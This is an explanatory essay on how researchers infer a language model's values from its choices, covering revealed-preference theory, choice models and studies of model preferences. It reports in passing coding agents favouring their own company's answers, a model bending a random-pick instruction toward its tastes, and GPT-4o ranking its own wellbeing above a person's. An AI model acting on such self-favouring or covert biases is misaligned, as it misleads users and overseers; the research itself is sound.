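# Inferring an AI system's values from its choices rather than its statements

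## What it means for a choice to show a value

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can favour one outcome, group or idea over another without saying so. Researchers can ask a model what it favours, or they can infer its values from what it picks, recommends and leaves out. For example, a user might complain to an assistant that their role at work does not suit them. The assistant could suggest taking the initiative to reshape the role, or using the mismatch to build new skills. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) read the first answer as valuing "personal agency" and the second as valuing "professional growth", though neither answer has to contain either phrase.

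Many everyday requests involve a choice between values. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the study, gives the example of a parent who asks for tips on looking after a new baby. The tips can favour caution or convenience, and it is hard to write a list that favours neither.

An output also contains more choices than its final recommendation. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for the influence of values in estimates, reading lists, random picks and the work of coding agents. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for it in advice about donations. Their tests supply an example of each kind:

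- Picking an option: friends ask a model to choose at random between a mountain hike and a nightclub, and it names one.
- Recommending: a user asks which of two recipients should get a donation.
- Giving a number: a user who may invest in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years.
- Including or omitting material: a user with a job offer asks for relevant research papers, and the model lists some and leaves out others.
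- Framing: the summary of one of those papers stresses what speaks for the new job, or what speaks against it.
- Refusing: a model declines to give donation advice when one recipient is involved and gives it when another is.
- Spending effort: a model works harder to complete a money transfer for one recipient than for another.
- Acting through tools: a coding agent opens a file of answers, each labelled with the name of a supposed author, and saves a second file with its picks for the best.

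Framing is probably the easiest of these to miss. In the job-offer test, the user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, often cited a management paper about employees who reshape their own jobs. In one summary, the model warned that there are limits to how far anyone can transform a badly matched role. In another, it pointed out that a team lead has the autonomy to do it. The summaries support opposite choices, though neither tells the user to stay or to go. An output's evaluative stance is the favourable or unfavourable attitude it conveys towards something, with or without evaluative words.

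### Two definitions of a value

Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or what ought to happen that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. Betley and colleagues count a preference as a value only if it follows from a general principle that isn't arbitrary. A model that favours whatever benefits the world has a value in this sense, and so does one that wants to help Anthropic's business.

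The first definition is much wider, and a reader can apply it to a single conversation. An orderly, careful answer expresses "clarity" and "thoroughness", two of the most common labels in the study. But an assistant that simply does what the user asks will also count as valuing "helpfulness", which is little evidence of what it would favour if the request left it free to choose. Under the second definition, a single choice is never enough to show a value. A preference for one hike over one nightclub counts only as part of a more general pattern. Betley and colleagues did find such patterns in the models' preferences, including low scores for morally controversial activities and for ones that could harm the user.

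The two definitions share enough to work with. Both treat a value as a general consideration about what is good or preferable that influences a model's outputs. Influence is the hardest part to show because it is causal. The outputs would have to differ if the consideration were absent or pointed the other way, and a regular pattern in the outputs is not enough to establish that.

The definition makes no claim about feelings, so a model could have values in this sense without having an inner life. Huang and colleagues judge values from patterns in responses and make no claims about a model's intrinsic properties. Betley and colleagues infer values from behaviour or from direct questions, and do not assume that a model that favours its maker in one setting will do so in every setting. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "preference" to mean a disposition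 to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Saying, imagining and doing

Alphabetizing words is a good test case because it is dull work. A researcher can ask a model whether it prefers short lists to long ones, and the reply is a stated preference. The researcher can also describe a clerk who has a list of 40 words and a list of 80, and ask the model which one it would take in the clerk's place. The answer is a hypothetical choice, because nobody has to sort anything. If the researcher instead supplies both lists and requires the model to name one and then sort it, the model makes a carried-out choice.

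Wang and colleagues offered a model tasks in two sizes, one twice as long as the other, ranging from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. The model named its choice on the first line and then immediately did the task. The researchers also offered creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors, in two sizes, because a model that always picks the shorter version may only be avoiding length. If the model dislikes tedium, it should choose the shorter version more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative.

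Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and researchers disagree about whether a hypothetical choice can reveal one. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, say that it can. They asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and treated the answer as the stated preference. Then they gave the models a scenario in which they controlled a self-driving car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else, and treated that answer as the revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the car scenario is still a story, and that the models had no good reason to think they faced an actual choice.

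The objection seems right, though the line between real and hypothetical choices is less sharp than it looks. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same pick-then-perform instruction but reads the choice from the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B as the first piece of its reply, before it has done any work. Wang and colleagues cut off one set of longer tasks after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which the model could not know in advance. In both designs, the choice differs from a hypothetical one because the model is told that work will follow. Writing eighty words takes a person time and patience, but it is unknown whether it burdens a model at all. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens as a stand-in for effort.

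Hypothetical choices can be very consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking to some of the hypothetical choices of seven models, then used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94 per cent of the time on average. A model can be this consistent about imagined outcomes even if the ranking has no effect on anything else it does.

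### Runs, reasoning text and judges

Models usually generate text with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers, each called a run. A single run is almost no evidence of a model's values. Suppose a user wants to invest in the company that made the model, and the model puts the chance of an AI bubble bursting at 30 per cent. Nobody can tell from that answer whether the planned investment affected the number. If many runs give lower numbers for that company than for its rivals, the difference needs an explanation. Betley and colleagues therefore compare distributions of answers, and say they cannot determine whether any particular run was biased.

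Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is sometimes a fair record of why the model answered as it did, but a value can also shift the answer without leaving any trace in the text, which is called covert influence. For many commercial models, outside researchers see only a summary of the reasoning.

Because there are too many responses for people to read, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of another. Huang and colleagues used Claude to label the values in Claude's own conversations. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8 per cent of the time. But an accurate label doesn't establish what caused an answer, since "professional growth" can describe an answer without being the value that produced it. The researchers also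 warn that Claude may label helpfulness too readily because its training stressed it so much. Judge models can also disagree with one another. When Wang and colleagues had twenty models label the same questions on features such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be, agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What else could produce the pattern

Suppose a researcher asks a model a hundred times which of two charities a user should support, and it names the same one eighty times. The model may value what that charity does, but there are at least six other explanations, and each predicts something that a researcher can check.

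A model's choice may reflect an instruction rather than a value. The developer's standing instructions, which users often do not see, could favour one cause, or the user could have hinted at a favourite. Slama and colleagues criticise earlier work because researchers who tell a model how to act cannot then say whether the behaviour came from its preferences. They measured preferences in one set of queries and collected donation advice in separate ones, with no instruction to act on the preferences. Even so, their request for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and they concede that models may have taken this as permission to bring in their own tastes. If a model stops favouring a cause when the instruction is removed, its choice reflected the instruction. It is much better evidence of a value if the model keeps favouring the cause despite a contrary instruction, such as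 a request to pick at random.

A factual belief, such as that one charity does more good per pound, can produce the same eighty picks, so it helps to measure beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then work out which weighting of good and bad outcomes best explains those decisions. For example, a model might put the chance of an infection at 20 per cent and still recommend antibiotics. If it is minimising expected harm, it must count a missed infection as more than four times as bad as a needless prescription, because at exactly four times the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A model that makes the same recommendation at 90 per cent need not count a missed infection as worse than a needless prescription.

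Betley and colleagues ran a simpler check on the coding agents. On one of two sets of questions, Anthropic's agent and OpenAI's agent each tended to favour answers labelled as their own company's work. When the researchers asked the agents to rate the models' abilities, the ratings did not match these picks, which suggests that the agents weren't favouring their company's answers just because they believed its model was better.

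Concern for the user's interest is a rival explanation that is itself a value under the definition above, so the question is which value explains the choice. When models picked leisure activities for a group of friends, they may have been trying to give the group a good weekend rather than choosing what they themselves had scored highly. Betley and colleagues collected scores for how good each activity would be for the user and compared them with the models' own preference scores. The preference scores usually predicted the picks better. Some controversial activities scored well for the user's welfare and badly on preference, and the models seldom picked them. Such cases help separate the two explanations, but there are too few of them. The two sets of scores are so closely correlated that the researchers do not rule out concern for the user as the explanation.

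A refusal may come from a rule the model was trained to follow. A model that will not discuss one of the charities, for example, may be reacting to a sensitive topic. A flat rule against donation advice should produce refusals equally often for every recipient. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each of 72 recipients, and all five of their models refused more often when the recipient ranked lower in their preferences. This is evidence against a flat rule, but training could have taught the models caution about controversial recipients in particular, producing both the low rankings and the refusals. A trained refusal can still show a value, since a model's values presumably come from training too. Whether it does depends on how general the behaviour is. If rewording a request without changing its substance ends the refusals, the model learned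 to react to particular words.

Any check should start with the most mundane explanations for a choice, which are position and wording. A model that tends to answer "A" will seem to prefer whatever the researcher lists first. Showing every pair in both orders exposes this, because the picks then split evenly between the two options. The effects of wording are harder to identify. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. Such changes often moved the answers of leading models by more than the typical difference between countries. They also repeated an earlier forced-choice study with an added option to declare indifference, and did not reproduce its main findings. Without that option, a model with no preference still has to pick something,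 and its pick then looks like a preference.

Finally, the model may lack an ability the test assumes, such as ranking a long list, picking at random, or finishing the longer task. A control task that needs the same skill but involves no value can help rule this out. Slama and colleagues had their models rank the recipients alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly, so the preference rankings did not come from confusion about how to rank. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) statistically estimates a model's preferences together with its lapses and imprecision, so that careless choices are not mistaken for preferences.

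When a model is asked to pick leisure activities at random, its picks can reflect both its ability and its values. Models are poor at producing randomness unaided, but that alone doesn't explain why the picks would follow the model's own tastes. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the correlation between how much it liked an activity and how often it picked it was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A coin-flip tool lowered this to 0.14, so part of the problem was that the model lacked a source of randomness. A clock that reports the time to a millionth of a second would have worked just as well, but with the clock the correlation was still 0.53. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often read the clock first and decided afterwards which readings would count for which activity.

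## What can be deduced from choices in theory

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy, since nobody can directly measure how much satisfaction a purchase brings. A shopper who buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money reveals a preference for tea. An observer learns very little from one purchase, but the purchases in a long record can be inconsistent with each other, and later economists worked out exactly when they are.

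### Consistent choices

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, anyone who picks x when y is available must not pick y on another occasion when x is available. The rule compares two options at a time, so it can miss contradictions among three or more. Suppose that a model, offered tasks in pairs, picks writing a poem over translating a letter, translating a letter over sorting a list, and sorting a list over writing a poem. It has faced each pair only once, so it hasn't broken the weak axiom. But no fixed ranking fits these picks, because the first two put the poem above the list and the third puts it below. If the model then has to choose from all three tasks, it breaks the weak axiom whichever it picks. If it picks the poem, for example, it has turned down the list, which it earlier picked over the poem.

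*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the generalised axiom for shoppers. A shopper reveals a preference for what she buys over anything that would have cost the same or less, and the preference is strict if the alternative would have cost less. The axiom forbids a chain of these preferences, of any length, from leading back to its starting point if at least one of them is strict.

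The strictness condition is needed because someone who is indifferent can choose in a circle without contradicting herself. If a shopper pays £10 for fruit when cake costs £9, and she always wants more of something, she can't be indifferent between them, because she could have bought the cake and spent the remaining pound on something else. A forced choice between tasks leaves nothing over to spend, so it can't rule out indifference in this way. If a model's choices between the poem, the letter and the list form a circle, its preferences may be inconsistent, or it may have no preference and be breaking ties. Researchers have to assume that each choice reflects a strict preference or find a way to detect indifference, such as the extra option that Khan and colleagues added.

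In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that the generalised axiom captures everything that utility maximisation implies for a finite set of purchases. If the purchases satisfy it, there is a utility function under which everything the shopper bought was at least as good as anything else she could have afforded. If they violate it, no function that always increases with the amount consumed will do. The test comes down to finding a utility number u and a positive weight λ for each purchase, such that for every two purchases s and t:

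u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

The weight λ_t can be read as the value of an extra pound at the time of purchase t. A computer can easily check whether such numbers exist.

The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the choices, but many others will fit too. If an agent always picks the poem over the letter and the letter over the list, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its choices as well as 100, 2 and 1. Without the assumption that the shopper wants more, the test rules out nothing. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function, under which everything is equally good, fits any purchases.

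Short tests are also easy to pass by luck. Three tasks make three pairs and eight patterns of picks. Only two of the eight are cycles, so a model that flips a coin for each pair looks consistent 75 per cent of the time. This is one reason to compare a model's consistency with that of randomly generated choices, as *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) does for moral questions.

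Even perfect consistency is weak evidence of a value. A model that always picks the option whose name comes first alphabetically never violates either axiom. It behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, but that function is unrelated to what is good or preferable.

### Noisy choices and scores

Taken literally, the weak axiom condemns almost every language model. A model that picks the poem over the letter in 80 runs and the letter over the poem in 20 has contradicted itself, though it clearly leans one way. Researchers therefore usually let utility determine the probability of a choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is the logistic function of the difference between their utilities:

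P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Under the formula, a model choosing between two options of equal utility picks each 50 per cent of the time, and if one option's utility is higher by 1, the model picks it 73 per cent of the time. The formula's predictions can also be tested. If a model picks the poem over the letter three times as often as the reverse, and the letter over the list by the same ratio, the odds multiply, so it should pick the poem over the list nine times out of ten.

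The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. He supposed that the appeal of each option varies from moment to moment along a bell curve, and that people pick whichever option appeals more at the time. The probability of choosing i over j is then Φ((u_i − u_j)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in appeal. If the appeal of each option instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different shape, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

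A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. When a model has to answer A or B, the odds depend only on the gap between the two scores divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. But the equivalence holds for any scores, including ones produced by a bias toward the letter A, so researchers have to test whether the scores behave like stable preferences.

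Many studies report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings. Multiplying a Bradley-Terry utility by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. The probability of choosing the higher-scored option is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), so a gap of 600 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^−1.5), or about 97 per cent. The table compares the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas, with Thurstone's scale set so that they agree at 75 per cent.

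| Elo gap | Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% | 92% |
| 600 | 3.45 | 97% | 98% |

The formulas differ mainly in the probability they assign to a strongly disfavoured option winning, so the choice between them seldom matters much. What the scores leave undetermined matters more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a paper on learning goals from comparisons, sets a useful standard by counting a model of choice as identifiable if unlimited choices would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. This is less demanding than recovering the original numbers. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, adding 5 to every utility changes no probability, because the 5 cancels in every comparison.

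A score inferred from choices has no natural zero. If sorting a list gets −300, the model may still be willing to sort lists; the score means only that the task ranks below others in the test. To show that a model would rather avoid the task, researchers need to include a reference point, such as the option of doing nothing.

The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. Halving the temperature doubles every fitted gap, even though the model's scores stay the same. A model with widely spread utilities may have strong preferences, or it may choose with little noise. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the option with the highest score, so its choices reveal only a ranking. It is therefore risky to conclude that one model values something twice as much as another because its Elo gap is twice as large.

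A fitting program will return scores even when the formula is wrong. Suppose a model picks the poem over the letter, the letter over the list, and the list over the poem, each 70 per cent of the time. Each task wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. Anyone who looks only at the scores will conclude that the model is indifferent, although it has a clear preference within every pair. Researchers need to check the predicted probabilities against the actual ones before they trust the scores.

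### Beliefs and values

Suppose that the scores are sound and the preferences consistent. A choice can still depend on beliefs, and the earlier example of antibiotics follows from a general rule. Let p be the probability that a patient is infected, as the doctor sees it, M the cost of missing an infection, and F the cost of a false alarm, which means treating someone who is healthy. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats the patient if p × M is at least (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, the decision to treat implies that

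M/F ≥ (1 − p)/p

If the doctor believes the risk is 20 per cent, this gives the factor of four from before. If the doctor believes it is 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.5, so a miss need only count as much as a false alarm. An observer who sees only the prescription can't tell whether the doctor is very worried about missing infections or thinks this patient is quite likely to have one.

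More decisions help if the observer knows the beliefs behind them. A doctor who treats at 20 per cent but not at 15 per cent must put the ratio between 4 (0.80/0.20) and about 5.7 (0.85/0.15). But if the observer is wrong about the beliefs, further decisions will make the wrong answer more precise. Suppose the risk for a group of patients is 50 per cent according to hospital records, but the doctor has never seen the records and believes it is 20 per cent. An observer who assumes that the doctor knows the records will infer only that the doctor weighs a miss at least as heavily as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor must weigh it at least four times as heavily.

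When choices have consequences over time, the decision-maker's patience is also unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that describe a decision-maker by a reward function, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a discount factor, which measures how much later rewards count. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next year may be impatient, or may doubt that the second payment will arrive.

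Researchers can ask a language model for its probabilities separately, as Yamin and colleagues did, or state the probabilities in the prompt. Stating them is simpler, but it solves the problem only if the model uses them instead of its own estimates.

### Goals and errors

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer the reward from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the central obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the behaviour even if the behaviour is optimal.

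A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. More plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. A woman who walks through the park to a café every morning may want the coffee, the walk or the company. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researchers, not the data.

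Better experiments can remove much of this ambiguity. If the café runs out of coffee and the woman still goes, coffee is a less likely explanation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose better actions more often but keep some randomness, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, with the same reward throughout, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. This is a good reason to test a suspected value in many settings.

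But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption, when the agent may be making systematic mistakes. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Call this its policy. Further observation can add nothing.
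2. The observer wants to explain the policy with two parts: a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes.
3. Any reward function fits any policy. Whatever the reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.
4. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate. But some absurd explanations are among the shortest. The agent may want nothing and follow its policy blindly, or it may want only to do whatever its policy prescribes. Once a program contains the policy, either explanation takes very little extra code, and every explanation that fits has to generate the policy somehow.
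5. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the agent wants the exact opposite and reliably does the worst it can by its own standards. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.
6. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for goods. An explanation of what they want has to separate this bias from their real interest in the goods, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

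Steps 3 to 5 rest on proofs, though the proofs about simplicity need a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Step 6 is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest part. A sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, particularly if people do work by pursuing goals with certain biases. But the conclusion doesn't depend on step 6. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be almost as short, so we could hardly use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

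Nobody believes that people who drink coffee every day hate it and are very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject such explanations because they share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

Fairly modest assumptions may be enough to infer an agent's values from its choices. Assuming that an agent usually chooses what it values more rules out an agent with the opposite values that chooses what it values less. It also rules out an agent that wants nothing, unless the choices between options are close to even. An agent that wants only to follow its own policy is harder to exclude, because anything it does satisfies that want. Requiring values to be general, as Betley and colleagues do, helps because "do whatever I would do" is just a list of the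 agent's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few assumptions, together with enough data, could settle the rest.

How much an observer can learn from choices depends on whether the observer's assumptions about the chooser are right. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who try to infer what simulated people with various biases want. An observer who mistook systematic errors for random noise could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to an initial guess. But an observer with a correct model of the bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a rational diner who likes cake even slightly more than fruit will always take the cake, so the choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. A diner who takes the nearer dessert unless the other is much better reveals a strong preference by reaching across the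 table for the cake.

Position bias poses the same problem in language models. Reversing the order of the options helps only because researchers already know what form the bias takes. The impossibility result applies only to inference from behaviour. Researchers can also inspect the internal workings of some language models, which may help them distinguish a goal from an error in ways that observing more choices could not.

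### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen objected that even a sensible person can violate the axioms. In an example from 1993, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, which breaks the weak axiom. She may like apples just as much in both cases, but she follows a norm against taking the last one.

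A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest believes about the host, which makes having tea there less appealing.

Defenders of revealed preference answer that the options were described too crudely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left" are different options, so the guest never reversed a preference between the same two things. This makes the guest's choices consistent with the axioms, but if any difference between menus can create a new option, no pattern of choice will ever count as inconsistent, and the theory can't be tested. Someone has to decide which differences are relevant, and that requires a view about the chooser's reasons, which is much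 of what Sen was asking for. Other defenders claim only that a utility function summarises choices and helps to predict new ones, whatever the motives behind them. That is reasonable for an economist forecasting sales, but it doesn't tell us what the chooser values.

A language model could easily behave like the dinner guest. It might stay neutral when the only alternative is to endorse charity A, but pick A when charity B is added as a third option, because the user now seems to want a comparison. A researcher who counted this as an inconsistency could miss a stable preference for A that the model had at first withheld because of a norm about endorsements.

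Other menu effects are harder to defend. Under the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to larger menus, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, plainly worse than one of the original two, could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. One could redescribe these options as well, but it is hard to think of a norm or information that would justify the shift. Researchers do best to decide before the test which menu changes ought to matter, since they can explain away almost any result afterwards.

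## Forced choices between described outcomes

A simple way to look for a language model's values is to describe two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in world poverty, and make the model pick one. These hypothetical choices are cheap, so a researcher can collect a great many of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used them to argue that language models have coherent value systems. Their procedure has seven steps, and other studies use variations on it:

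1. Write the outcomes. The researchers used 500 short descriptions, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.
2. Pair them. 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. The researchers began with a random selection and then added pairs that looked informative, because the two outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far.
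3. Ask the model which outcome it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer.
4. Swap the two options and ask again. In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times. The result for each pair is a proportion, such as 80 per cent for the fall in poverty.
5. Fit a score to each outcome. The researchers used Thurstone's formula but gave each outcome its own variance σ² as well as its own average utility μ, so that P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)).
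6. Use the scores to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting.
7. Sample sets of three outcomes and count how often the preferences go round in a circle.

### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models that did better on the exam had firmer preferences, and the fitted scores predicted more of their left-out choices. Their choices also contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were cycles, whereas coin flips would produce 25 per cent.

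Later work, such as Zhou and Ackerman's, supports the finding that hypothetical choices can be coherent. It is less clear why coherence grows with capability. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, but coherence could also grow because more capable models interpret the options more reliably and better predict which outcomes people generally think are good. The rankings of capable models also resembled each other more closely, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. Models that had only learned the conventional answers would converge in the same way.

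The procedure also produces coherent scores when a model plays a character. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its scores as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its scores as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One model can therefore produce several quite different orderings. The ordering it produces without a role still matters, because most users will use the model that way. But its coherence doesn't show that it belongs to the model any more deeply than the politicians' orderings do.

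The scores also helped predict answers to questions without fixed options. For example, the researchers asked models which painting they would save if a particular museum caught fire. On questions like this, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the scores are only a product of the A-or-B format, though these questions are also hypothetical.

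### A test of the axioms on moral questions

A fitted score depends on a formula for noise. Seror avoided needing one by testing the generalised axiom directly on answers collected from 39 models in October 2024. The models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives.

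The axiom was designed for shoppers with budgets. Opinions have no prices, so Seror limited the ratings a model could give, which forced it to make trade-offs between statements. In one type of round, a model's five ratings had to add up to 12, with the rating for the first statement counting double, so agreeing one point more with withholding the truth meant agreeing two points less in total with the other statements. Across 160 rounds, Seror varied which statement counted double and whether the model had to spread points of agreement or disagreement. In each round, the model picked from a list of 100 sets of ratings that met the condition.

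The lists were random draws, so a model's favourite answer was often missing, and even a model with stable views could break the axiom. Seror therefore measured how severe each model's violations were and compared the result with 1,000 sets of random picks from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were consistent enough to pass at the 5 per cent level. About two would pass by chance, so some of the seven probably have stable preferences over these answers. But their estimated ideal ratings ranged only from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, which makes it hard to distinguish a moderate moral view from a reluctance to take sides.

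This result is much less impressive than cycles in under 1 per cent of triples, most likely because comparing 100 lists of five numbers is much harder than choosing between A and B. Several models answered "Option 1" in every round. The 32 failures may therefore reflect the models' ability to do the task more than their morals.

### Exchange rates between lives

Utility scores can also suggest how much of one thing a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

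U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the model's utility for a single life, and a measures how much that utility rises with additional lives. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a), which is the number of lives in country 1 that have the same utility as one life in country 2.

The researchers found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives, and one atheist's life as worth about ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

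These numbers are shocking but easy to misread, because the formula divides by a. An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a utility gap of 2.3 between the countries when a is 1, or from a gap of 0.23 when a is 0.1. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, a model with the larger gap would choose the favoured country 99 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A model with the smaller gap would do so only 59 per cent of the time, but its choices would also depend little on whether one person or ten would be saved. Both models treat ten lives in one country as equal to one in the other, but only the first has a strong national bias. The second model's exchange rate mostly reflects its indifference to the number of lives saved.

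Khan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depends on forcing it to choose. They used the same 11 countries and presented every pair in both orders. When the model had to answer on a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score. They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their results neither confirm nor refute the ten-to-one rate. They also did not test whether preferences are coherent across the wider set of outcomes.

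GPT-4o may value these lives equally and use its forced answers to break ties. Or it may lean towards some countries but follow a norm against ranking lives whenever it can, like Sen's guest who leaves the last apple. Varying the numbers would help to separate these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save ten people in one country over one person in another. If it still answers "No preference", it is probably avoiding the question. Even a tie-break could do harm if a system allocating scarce medicine always broke ties against the same country.

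### Paying for a hotel room

Money is a more convenient unit than lives for measuring how much a model values something. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user who relied on them for every decision. The rooms differed in price, floor, view and four other features. From 240 such choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature raised a room's utility and how much each extra Hong Kong dollar lowered it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature. For example, if club access adds 1.2 to utility and every extra HK$1,000 subtracts 1, access is worth HK$1,200 to the model.

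Unlike the utility gaps, this ratio does not depend on the temperature, because the temperature scales the effects of club access and price by the same factor.

The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars. The first number in each cell comes from the original order of the rooms, and the second from a repeat with the two rooms swapped. The last column comes from an earlier study of human guests.

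| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models paid more than people for club access and a refundable booking, and less for the view. The statistical model explained Gemini's choices best and Llama's worst. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models because their choices fitted the statistical model badly, they tended to pick whichever room came first, and some seemed to prefer higher prices. This agrees with the finding that coherence grows with capability, in a setting much closer to what assistants do.

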